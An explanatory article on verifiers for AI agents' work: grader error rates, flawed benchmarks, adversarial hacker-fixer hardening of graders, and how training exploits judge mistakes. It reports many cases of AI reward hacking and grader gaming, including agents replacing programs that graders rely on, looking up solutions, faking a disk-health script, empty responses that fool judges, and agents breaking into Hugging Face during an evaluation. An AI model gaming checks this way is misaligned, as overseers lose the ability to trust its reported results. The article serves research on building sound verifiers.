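# Adversarial verifiers for checking the outputs of AI agents

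## What it means to verify an AI agent's work

An *agent* is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, for example by running commands, editing files or changing database entries. A *verifier* is anything that decides whether an agent's work is acceptable or gives it a score. A verifier is *adversarial* if developers have trained or repaired it against an opponent who tries to get bad work accepted, or if its own job is to refute the work. Developers use verifiers to measure agents, to pick the best of several attempts, to stop a bad action before it takes effect, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that shifts a model towards whatever behaviour scores well. *Who Verifies the Agents?*, a 2026 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, calls verification the fundamental bottleneck on the way to reliable agents.

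### One bug, five places to look

Django, a Python framework for building websites, has a function that prints a year as two digits, and for a time it handled years before 1000 incorrectly. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) compares two patches (sets of edits to the source code) for this bug. One takes the remainder of the year after division by 100 and pads it to two digits. The other calls `format(year, "04d")`, which in ordinary Python pads the year to four digits, and keeps the last two. Both should print 76 for the year 476, and most Python programmers would accept either one. But the second patch crashes because Django's date module defines its own `format` function, which replaces Python's within that module and works on dates, not bare numbers.

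Suppose an agent has written the crashing patch and submitted it. The agent's final answer, a message saying that the bug is gone, is the easiest thing for a verifier to read but also the weakest evidence. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked". The agent has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. A run's *outcome* is what it leaves behind, such as a reservation or a patched file. Its *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results that led to that outcome.

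The agent's stated reasoning is part of the trajectory, but here it would mislead a verifier. The argument that 476 becomes 0476 and then 76 is sound for Python's own `format`, so a verifier that follows it step by step makes the same mistake. The trajectory's tool calls are more useful because they show whether the agent ever ran its code on an early year. A verifier that sees only the changed lines has no hint of the mistake, which appears only several hundred lines down in the complete file. In the live environment, with Django installed, a verifier can confirm the mistake with a single call using the year 476.

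Ugare and Chandra found some evidence that giving a verifier more access does not always make it much more accurate. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to decide, without running the repository's code, whether each of 200 agent-written patches matched a known correct one. It was right 86.0% of the time with only the problem statement and the patches, 87.5% with the full text of the modified files, and 87.0% with tools to explore the whole repository. These gains amount to only two or three patches. Accuracy rose to 93.0% when the model had the same tools and also had to fill in a template with explicit premises, a trace of each test and evidence for each claim. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 did improve a little with access alone (80.0% to 84.5%), and improved further with the template (91.5%).

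### Graders, judges, critics and their errors

The *generator* is the model or agent whose work is being checked. A *grader*, in the narrow sense, is a verifier made of code, such as a test for the Django bug that calls the function with 476 and compares the result with "76". Anthropic also uses the word for models and human reviewers. A *judge* is a language model asked for a verdict or a score. A *critic* has to name a specific fault, for instance that `format` on the changed line refers to Django's function and that the year 476 will crash it. Anyone can test such a claim, which is hard to do with a bare "7 out of 10".

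*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes model-based verifiers as expressive but hard to control and prone to error, and code as reliable and easy to interpret but limited in what it can check. A model can judge whether a patch is readable, which no short script can do, but its judgment may change from one run to the next.

A verifier can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. The table below uses a harder experiment by Ugare and Chandra, with 170 pairs of patches that different agents wrote for the same bugs. Both patches pass the project's tests in 100 pairs, and only one does in the other 70. If a passing patch in each pair serves as the reference, the verifier has to decide whether to accept the other patch. The counts are calculated from the percentages Ugare and Chandra report for Opus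 4.5 with the template.

| | Good patch | Bad patch |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 93 | 12 (false acceptances) |
| Verifier rejects | 7 (false rejections) | 58 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of bad work that the verifier passes, here 12 of 70, or about 17%. The *false rejection rate* is the share of good work that it fails, here 7 of 100. (The share of accepted patches that are bad is a different quantity, which also depends on how many bad patches are submitted.) With an ordinary prompt, the same model made 15 false acceptances and 22 false rejections. The template therefore raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% mostly by reducing false rejections, and it did much less to keep out bad code than the gain in accuracy suggests.

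These counts require a *ground truth*, the trusted label or test used to judge whether the verifier's verdicts are right. Ugare and Chandra established ground truth by running the tests.

### Checking the outcome or checking the steps

Outcome verification checks only the final result, while process verification checks each step of the work. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes the tradeoffs between them. Outcome verifiers are relatively easy to train because they need only a label on the final answer. Process verifiers give finer feedback but need a label for every step, and human labeling is slow and expensive. Many projects therefore generate the labels automatically, counting a step as correct if a model continuing from that point can reach the right final answer within a fixed number of tries. This is a proxy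 for correctness, and it may mislabel a bad step as correct when a strong model recovers from it.

Anthropic recommends grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test designer didn't anticipate. For example, a check that requires the agent to open certain files in a certain order would fail a correct Django fix if the agent had worked in a different order.

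This advice is sensible only when the outcome shows everything that matters. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, points out that tests on the final repository cannot show whether the agent worked out the fix or looked up the original one. In its data, the agent's patches passed 60.0% of the time overall and 72.3% of the time in runs where the agent had retrieved solution material. Those retrievals are a case of *reward hacking*, which means earning a verifier's approval without doing the intended task. The finished patch may be flawless, so a verifier can detect the retrieval only from the trajectory.

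### When checking is easier than producing

Fixing the Django bug requires finding the right function, understanding it and writing new code, whereas trying one early year can be enough to check a fix. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes several forms of this asymmetry in language models. One is factual, since picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it. Another is computational and comes from the P versus NP question, which concerns problems whose solutions are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find.

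Some direct evidence suggests that the asymmetry holds for current models. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own step-by-step solutions to open-ended problems in frontier mathematics, and human annotators determined which steps were correct. All three models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, with exceptions on only a few problems. This is a low bar, though, because a model that approved every step without reading it would exactly match the share it had written correctly.

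The asymmetry shrinks, and can reverse, when a task has many acceptable answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that a generator needs only one correct answer, so its job gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, while a verifier has to separate correct answers from incorrect ones right at the boundary. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write graders for 222 agent tasks, giving each model the same instruction and environment that a solver would get, and then ran the graders on hidden solutions. Depending on the model, the graders rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. One grader for a banking task failed all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless read-only query. A grader for the Django bug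 would make the same mistake if it searched the patch for a division by 100 and failed every fix that gets the last two digits some other way.

An opponent makes checking harder again, because the verifier has to hold up against everything they might submit, and a single gap is enough to let bad work through. *The Verification Horizon* argues that for coding agents, checking a solution is already harder than producing one, the reverse of the classical intuition, because plausible patches are now easy to produce, the user's intent is never fully written down, and training pushes the agent towards whatever the verifier misses. This seems too strong as a general claim, since for a bug like the Django one, a well-chosen input still shows whether a patch is correct. But somebody has to think of that input, which for the Django bug was the year 476, and a large task may have hundreds of such inputs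 with nobody to list them.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

In one sense of "adversarial", an attacker tries to fool the verifier. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., 2026) describes a loop in which one model, the hacker, tries to earn full marks without doing the task, and another, the fixer, repairs the verifier after each success. The loop keeps a repair only if a reviewer approves it, known good solutions still pass, and an honest solver succeeds in a fresh attempt at the task. The resulting verifier can be measured by its *attack success rate*, the share of deliberate attempts in which an attacker gets bad work accepted.

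In the other use, the verifier tries to refute the work. For the Django patch, it would look for an input that breaks the function and report the one it found. Some designs have the refuter look for flaws in the checks themselves. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a critic that tries to describe a situation in which every planned check passes but the work is wrong, or one in which a check would fail correct work. A verifier of this kind may never have been tested against an attacker, in which case its resistance to deception is unknown.

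A stern prompt is the easiest way to make a verifier sound adversarial, but a sceptical tone neither trains the model against an attacker nor tests it against one. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes a prompt that makes an agent a hostile reviewer of the patch it has just submitted: "Assume it is wrong until you prove otherwise." The prompt may well catch bugs, since it also has the agent write throwaway tests with expected results derived from the requirement. However, *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent reviewing its own work uses the same interpretation that produced the patch. An agent that mistook `format` for Python's own function while writing the patch will probably do so again while reviewing it, however hostile its instructions.

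Resistance to attack also isn't enough to make a verifier useful, because a verifier can resist attacks by rejecting nearly everything. Yin and colleagues separate deliberate attacks from ordinary errors in their hidden solutions. On tasks that involve changing the state of an environment, the graders written by GPT-5.6-sol accepted none of the attacks, but they also accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

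The practice of hardening a verifier against an attacker comes from adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it. The idea of having a verifier try to refute an agent's output comes from interactive proofs, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust, and from debate, where two models argue opposite sides before a judge.

### Six design choices

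Verifiers differ in what they see, when they run, which part their developers train or repair, what the attacker may know, where the ground truth comes from, and what they return.

The Django patch showed how much depends on what the verifier sees. Sun and colleagues formalize this by requiring each check to specify whether the record of the run is enough to settle it or whether the evidence must come from the delivered files and programs. The record alone can never settle a check of the second kind.

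A verifier can run after the agent has finished, which is enough for a patch that still awaits review but too late to stop a refund or a database deletion. The verifier in *PolicyGuard* (2026) therefore runs before each action that would change something, and returns PASS or BLOCK with a short explanation. Verifying every step takes a lot of compute, so *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) has a model decide during the run which steps to verify, based on how uncertain the agent seems, how much depends on the step and how likely the step is to do harm.

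Developers may train or repair the weights of a judge or critic, the code of a grader (as in the work of Zeng and colleagues), or the generator and verifier together. Other approaches, such as Li and colleagues' method or a stern prompt, need no training.

An attack success rate means very little without a description of what the attacker knew, because that knowledge can change the result enormously. Zeng and colleagues tested their repaired graders on 102 command-line tasks against Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that had done the repairs. Without hints, 12.1% of its attacks succeeded. With a collection of publicly documented exploits, 5.2% succeeded, probably because the exploits fitted the old graders and distracted the model from the new ones. When the model could read the grader's source code, 63.1% succeeded.

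The source of the ground truth determines what "correct" means in every other number. Tests are the usual source, but they can be faulty. Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their 267 initial tasks because of defects in the original graders or answer keys. People can also judge work quite differently from tests. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the software projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent patches that passed the tests. So even if a verifier has a false acceptance rate of zero against the tests, maintainers could still reject about half of the patches it accepts.

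A verifier may return a score, a verdict, a counterexample or an evidence record. Scores are convenient for ranking, but they can bunch together. When Sun and colleagues ran an earlier score-based system, LLM-as-a-Verifier, on 180 agent runs, 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. For the crashing Django patch, a score might be 0.48, a verdict would be "reject", and a counterexample would be the year 476. An evidence record would hold the requirement, the command that tested it and the resulting error, so that a second person could rerun the command and see the crash.

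## What fixed benchmarks miss

A *static benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with fixed graders. Developers use it to score a model before it does real work or separately from that work. In Terminal-Bench, a typical example, each task gives an agent an instruction and the command line of an isolated computer, and tests then check the result. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, and an agent's score is the share it passes. *Dynamic verification* means checking one run, during or after it, with checks that someone chose for that run or keeps updating as agents change.

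A company can use benchmark scores to choose between two agents. Once the chosen agent submits a patch, the company needs to know whether that patch works, and a score of 80% on other people's tasks is only weak evidence that it does.

### A score for many tasks and a verdict on one run

A benchmark score is an average, so it can be useful even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 with automated checks and a language-model judge. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks and published the corrected tasks as version 2.1. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points. Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

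The ranking of the agents barely changed. Spearman's rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.958, where 1 means that the two rankings agree completely. Its formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of agents and d is the number of places each one moves. For 19 agents with no ties, 0.958 means that the squared moves add up to about 48, as if 12 agents had moved two places each and the other seven had not moved. The defects probably changed the ranking so little because a broken task lowers most agents' scores by about the same amount.

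Rankings are less robust when agents have similar scores. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software bugs with tests that people have checked by hand. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that incorrect patches could pass the tests in only 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks, yet 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

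Averaging across runs doesn't remove the error in any single run. If an agent fails one of the 28 defective tasks, the cause may be the instruction, the grader or outside software that has changed since the benchmark's release. The stable ranking doesn't help someone decide what to do with that agent's work.

A published score also depends on the harness, which is the software that prompts a model and carries out its tool calls. Buchanan, Linderman and Re kept the OpenAI model fixed and switched the harness from Codex to Terminus-2, and accuracy on version 2.1 fell by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so Terminus-2, the slower harness, was running out of time on work the model could do. A user with a different harness or a shorter time limit can't assume that the published score applies.

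### Graders with a known answer

Benchmark developers know at least one correct solution to each task, so they can test a grader before relying on it. Snorkel AI, a data company that contributes to Terminal-Bench, says that for each new task, the reference solution must score 1 and doing nothing must score 0. It says reviewers also tell agents to cheat, to see whether they can game the grader. Nobody can test a grader this way for a patch that a user requests, because a user who already had a correct patch wouldn't need the agent.

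Even so, at least one well-known benchmark would have failed the do-nothing test. τ-bench evaluates customer-service agents, and some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed under the rules. The agent is supposed to look up the rules and refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

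Zhu and colleagues used such cases to develop the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers two kinds of validity. A benchmark has *task validity* if an agent can succeed at each task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. It has *outcome validity* if the grader correctly determines whether the agent succeeded. The τ-bench tasks lack task validity because an agent can pass them by doing nothing, without knowing the ticketing rules. SWE-bench Verified lacks outcome validity wherever a wrong patch passes the tests.

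Of ten popular benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing a single task. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, overstated performance by 5.2% because of flaws in its text matching. Using the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

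KernelBench shows that a grader can be wrong even when it has a correct program to compare against. Its tasks ask for fast programs for graphics chips, and the grader runs each submission and a correct version on randomly generated inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that these inputs covered too few cases, which inflated the measured share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. One of their examples is ReLU, a function that returns zero for every negative number. A test that used only negative inputs would accept a program that always returned zero.

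Known answers can also leak. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that the most common form of reward hacking on the benchmark was agents finding solutions on the internet. The maintainers later removed two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public.

### Two audits of the same attacks

Developers usually write a benchmark's grader once, while the agents it grades keep changing. To test how many graders an agent could get past, Zeng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks of terminal work. They told the models to look for shortcuts but didn't show them the graders' code. The graders passed 4,848 runs, of which a language-model judge classed 3,632 as exploits and the rest as legitimate solutions. The exploits affected 409 tasks, or 22%. The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand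 and found no mistakes by the judge, though with a sample that small its error rate could still be about 6%.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, reported lower figures, with 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) exploitable. Both papers describe the same three models, five benchmarks and number of successful exploits.

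| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks examined | 1,968 | 1,860 |
| Exploitable tasks | 323 (16%) | 409 (22%) |
| – in SETA, a set of automatically generated tasks | 238 | 238 |
| – in the Terminal-Bench family | 85 | 171 |
| Exploitable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13 of 89 | 47 of 89 |
| Confirmed exploit runs | 3,632 | 3,632 |

The totals differ because 108 tasks appear in more than one benchmark and the June figure counts them twice. This follows from the breakdown in *Terminal Wrench* (2026), the paper released with the data. Removing the duplicates would raise the June share only from 16.4% to 17.4%. The rest of the increase comes from 86 more exploitable tasks, all in the Terminal-Bench family. New attacks probably don't explain these, since the number of exploit runs is identical. The researchers may have changed how they matched runs to tasks shared by several versions of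 Terminal-Bench, but this is only an inference from the totals. *Terminal Wrench* gives yet another count for the same number of runs, 331 exploitable tasks, including 14 in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

The overall result is reasonably reliable, at roughly 17% to 22% of distinct tasks. The range for Terminal-Bench 2.0 is 15% to 53%, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion about that benchmark.

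All of these shares probably underestimate how many graders a capable agent could exploit, because a task counts as safe whenever three particular models failed to break it. Zeng and colleagues later tested 102 unmodified Terminal-Bench tasks, giving each model three attempts per task and no hints. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the three models from the audit, got past the graders on 37% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, got past the same graders on 87%, so a grader that looks safe at release may not be safe a few months later.

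The exploits fall into two broad kinds. Some interfere with the grading, for example by replacing a program that the grader relies on. To counter this, Terminal-Bench 3.0 runs the grader in an isolated container that receives only the files the agent produced. In other exploits, the agent produces output that passes the grader's checks without doing the task. When one task asked for a script to monitor the health of several disks, the agent wrote a script that ignored the diagnostic data and guessed each disk's condition from its name. Isolating the grader doesn't prevent this, because the grader didn't check whether the script's report was based on the diagnostic data.

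One grader can also have several unrelated weaknesses. In a task that asked agents to set up a virtual display, they found three separate ways to pass without doing so. Fixing only the first one reported would have left the other two open.

### When agents cheat without being told to

The agents in these audits were instructed to cheat, so the results describe the graders, not the agents' normal behavior. But agents also cheat in ordinary evaluations. Zhong and colleagues cite METR's finding that o3, an OpenAI model, reward-hacked in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

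METR's June 2026 measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, shows how much cheating can affect a benchmark result. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time. A task's length is how long it would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

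In an invented example, ten runs on tasks of a certain length include four honest successes, three passes obtained by cheating and three failures. The success rate is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 57% if they are left out, and 70% if they count as successes, as the grader scored them. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%, so tasks of this length are beyond the horizon under the first rule but within it under the other two. If the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, the choice of rule can move the horizon a long way.

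METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two larger figures are rough at best. Longer tasks would make them more precise, but they wouldn't settle how to score cheating. A model that cheats may have been able to do the task honestly, in which case counting the run as a failure understates its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Unless METR accepts the grader's verdict, it also has to judge whether the model cheated in each run, and the overall score depends on those judgments.

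The maintainers of Terminal-Bench reached a similar position in their integrity update, which adds dynamic verification to a static benchmark. They now require the trajectory of every passing run on the 2.0 leaderboard, have a judge examine it, and change the score to zero if they find reward hacking. Submitters can challenge the judge's claims.

*Terminal Wrench* reports that a language-model judge with access to the agent's reasoning separated exploits from legitimate runs with an AUC of 0.97. This means the judge would rate a randomly chosen exploit as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate run 97% of the time. Without the reasoning, the AUC fell to 0.92. This suggests that a judge can catch many exploits from actions alone, though less accurately.

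### Graders that reject correct work

A judge that examines only passing runs can reduce false acceptances, but it cannot find correct solutions that the grader failed. OpenAI's 2026 audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, found that graders also reject correct solutions. A test that requires a detail missing from the bug report, such as a particular name for a new function, can reject a correct patch.

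False rejections matter more as agents improve. Suppose that 5 tasks out of 100 have tests that no correct solution can pass. Those tasks account for a tenth of the failures of an agent that scores 50, but half the failures of an agent that scores 90. A developer who studies the better agent's failures to find out what it can't do will spend much of the time looking at faults in the benchmark.

The corrections to Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by up to 12 points, through work that agents could already do or could do once the tasks were fixed. Buchanan and colleagues found that, in failed runs on the tasks they changed, 28.8% of the tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) had gone into what version 2.1 verifies as solvable work. Faulty graders weren't the only cause, since the corrections also covered instructions and environments.

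Correct work can also fail for trivial reasons. Zhu and colleagues cite a case in which a benchmark's unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. In their checklist, they recommend that benchmark authors accept equivalent wordings and state any required format in the task. They also recommend guarding against accepting wrong answers, as when a grader matches the right phrase but ignores a "not" in front of it. A more permissive grader wrongly rejects fewer answers but is usually easier to fool, so authors who reduce one type of error have to check that they haven't increased the other.

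### Repeatability and cost

Static benchmarks remain better for comparing agents under the same conditions. If each run gets its own checks, a difference between two agents' scores may come from the checks. With a fixed grader, a researcher can test a new agent months later and compare its results with the old ones, provided nothing else important has changed.

Terminal-Bench's notes on version 4.0 give an explicit rule for classifying changes to the benchmark, based on the three parts of its version number. A change to the first number means that the tasks or the agent's environment have changed, so everyone has to run their agents again. A change to the second means that only the graders have changed. Old runs then need new grades, which is possible because the benchmark saves the files that each agent produced. A change to the third marks changes such as corrections to the documentation,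 which don't affect old results.

This makes it possible to correct a grader's mistakes without new runs. According to Snorkel AI's *Data development*, version 4.1 keeps the 66 tasks of version 4.0 and makes its graders harder to exploit.

Maintaining a benchmark gradually changes what it measures. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight were too easy to be informative, because all the latest models solved them in all five attempts. Scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 are therefore not directly comparable, even for an unchanged agent.

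A fixed grader also usually costs very little to run compared with the agent. Somebody has to write the tests, but every later evaluation can reuse them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion, which is over 300 million per task across all attempts, though much of that is probably text that the model rereads at each step. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists a cost of $9,600 beside the Sonnet 5 run. A judge that reads even a small part of such a trajectory costs much more than a test script, and that cost recurs with every run.

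## How optimisation exposes a verifier's errors

A verifier that rarely accepts bad work can still let some through if the agent gets many attempts. If each bad attempt passes independently with probability f, the verifier rejects all n with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 5% and n = 20, that probability is 64%. Reducing it to 5% over 20 attempts would require a verifier that passes only about one bad attempt in 390.

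Real attempts aren't independent, because a verifier tends to repeat its mistakes on the same task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an attack on the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The attacker got a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. Two independent attempts would have given 33%, so retries helped much less than the formula predicts.

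### Picking the best of many attempts

Developers often have a model make several attempts and keep the one that the verifier scores highest, which is called best-of-n selection. M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyze its effect in an idealized model where true quality G and the verifier's score P both follow a standard normal distribution, with correlation ρ. Then G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²)Z, where Z is noise unrelated to the score. Choosing the highest P doesn't change Z's average of zero, so the expected true quality of the chosen attempt is ρ times the expected highest score.

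Among 16 attempts, the highest verifier score is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation ρ between score and true quality is 0.5, the true quality of that attempt is on average about 0.88 standard deviations above the mean. The gain in score is twice the gain in quality, but choosing the highest-scoring attempt still improves quality, and choosing from more attempts improves it further.

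Real judges can do worse than this. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them without running them. As the number of programs to choose from grew from 1 to 16, the model's approval of its chosen program rose from about 47% to 88%, but the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

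A better judge loses less of the true reward as the number of candidates grows. M and Karmakar had Claude Haiku 4.5 write solutions to Python problems and compared each judge's choices with those made by running the tests. Haiku as judge obtained 84% of the true reward available from the tests when choosing between two candidates, and 73% when choosing among 32. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, the share fell from 86% to 82%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

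### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times and changes the model after each round. Several of the studies below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely, whether the verifier accepted them correctly or by mistake.

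Random verifier errors do surprisingly little harm to training. A good response earns an average reward of 1 − r, where r is the false rejection rate, and a bad one earns f, the false acceptance rate. The difference, J = 1 − f − r, is the strength of the training signal. As long as J is positive, training pushes in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of math problems, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. J isn't a complete guide, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed on only 30% of questions.

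Errors that the model can trigger are much more dangerous. In another experiment in the review, a verifier wrongly accepted responses that contained a particular word, and training against this verifier reduced the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, try to predict which errors a model will learn to exploit. They assume that training can reinforce a flawed response only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They define a flaw's *exposure* as N × p × f, the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per step at the start of training. Here N is the number of responses per step, p is the share that contain the flaw, and f is how often the judge accepts those responses.

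With 256 responses per step, a flaw that appears in 1% of responses and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3 accepted responses per step. A flaw that appears in 4% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1, so the model should exploit it first even though the judge is better at catching it.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems with seven different judges and looked for 14 kinds of empty response, such as a lone punctuation mark or a bare claim to be correct. The model produced these in 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data in varying amounts. The model then used them to exploit a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first kind it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false acceptance rate in only 6. In three control runs without the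 added responses, the model exploited none. The experiment therefore shows which kind a model exploits first once it produces several, but not how often these responses arise naturally.

A judge's accuracy poorly predicted whether it would be exploited. One judge with 97.9% accuracy on an ordinary test set was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while another with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge was also more likely to accept certain empty responses, which rarely appear in ordinary data.

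Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight tries. GRPO gives an accepted exploit a larger boost on these problems because few responses in its group are correct. In a group of eight responses where the judge accepts a share q, each accepted response gets a boost of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). Early in training, the judge accepted a fifth of the responses on hard problems, which gives a boost of about 1.9. On easy problems it accepted nearly two thirds, which gives a boost of about 0.7.

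Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one of the flaws, and the model exploited another flaw in every run. Blocking the flaw that the model had originally exploited first delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps out of 300. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw the model would exploit first in three of the four runs, but it doesn't predict what happens later, because a flaw that the judge accepts more often can overtake the first one.

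### Weak and strong judges in training

Those empty responses are easy for a person to spot, but errors in grading long answers are subtler. In rubric-based training, a judge decides which criteria on a list an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, and compared both with a panel of three frontier models.

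Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. They also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training (medical, science) | 83%, 76% | 92%, 92% |
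| New credits that the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293, at step 200 | 0.316, at the last checkpoint |

The HealthBench score of the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. The training reward didn't show this decline, because it kept rising until about the end of the run. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, so the peak might come at a different step in a repeat.

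The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the other, but both made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied the required content without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the required claim.

A more accurate judge also can't correct a bad rubric. The panel compared a model's answers before and after medical training with the strong judge. Using the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while 9% went to checking for errors or unwanted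 content. This weighting is a plausible explanation for the losses, but the researchers didn't test whether changing it would fix the problem.

### Judges with no reference answer

In self-play, a model can supply its own reward by answering questions and then judging the answers. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B this way on grade-school math problems. The judge had no reference answers, and Zhou used a hidden answer key only to measure accuracy. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used correctness as the reward instead, the judge's pass rate hardly changed, so the inflation came from training on the judge's approval.

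The accuracy was so low because Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first. A model's accuracy limits how far a judge can overrate it. Suppose the model is right with probability a, and the judge rejects a fraction r of right answers and passes a fraction f of wrong ones. The judge then passes a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f of all answers, which exceeds the model's accuracy by (1 − a)f − ar. This gap can't be larger than 1 − a, so the judge can overrate the model most on problems the model usually gets wrong. With reasoning switched on, the model was right 84% of the time before self-play, and the gap was only about 9 points.

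Judges that weren't used in the training also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers. Between the first and second rounds, the false acceptance rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 48% to 57%, and that of the larger Qwen3-14B rose from 57% to 77%. When Zhou used the unanimous verdict of three judges from different model families as the reward, the share of wrong answers that passed still rose from 41% to 73%.

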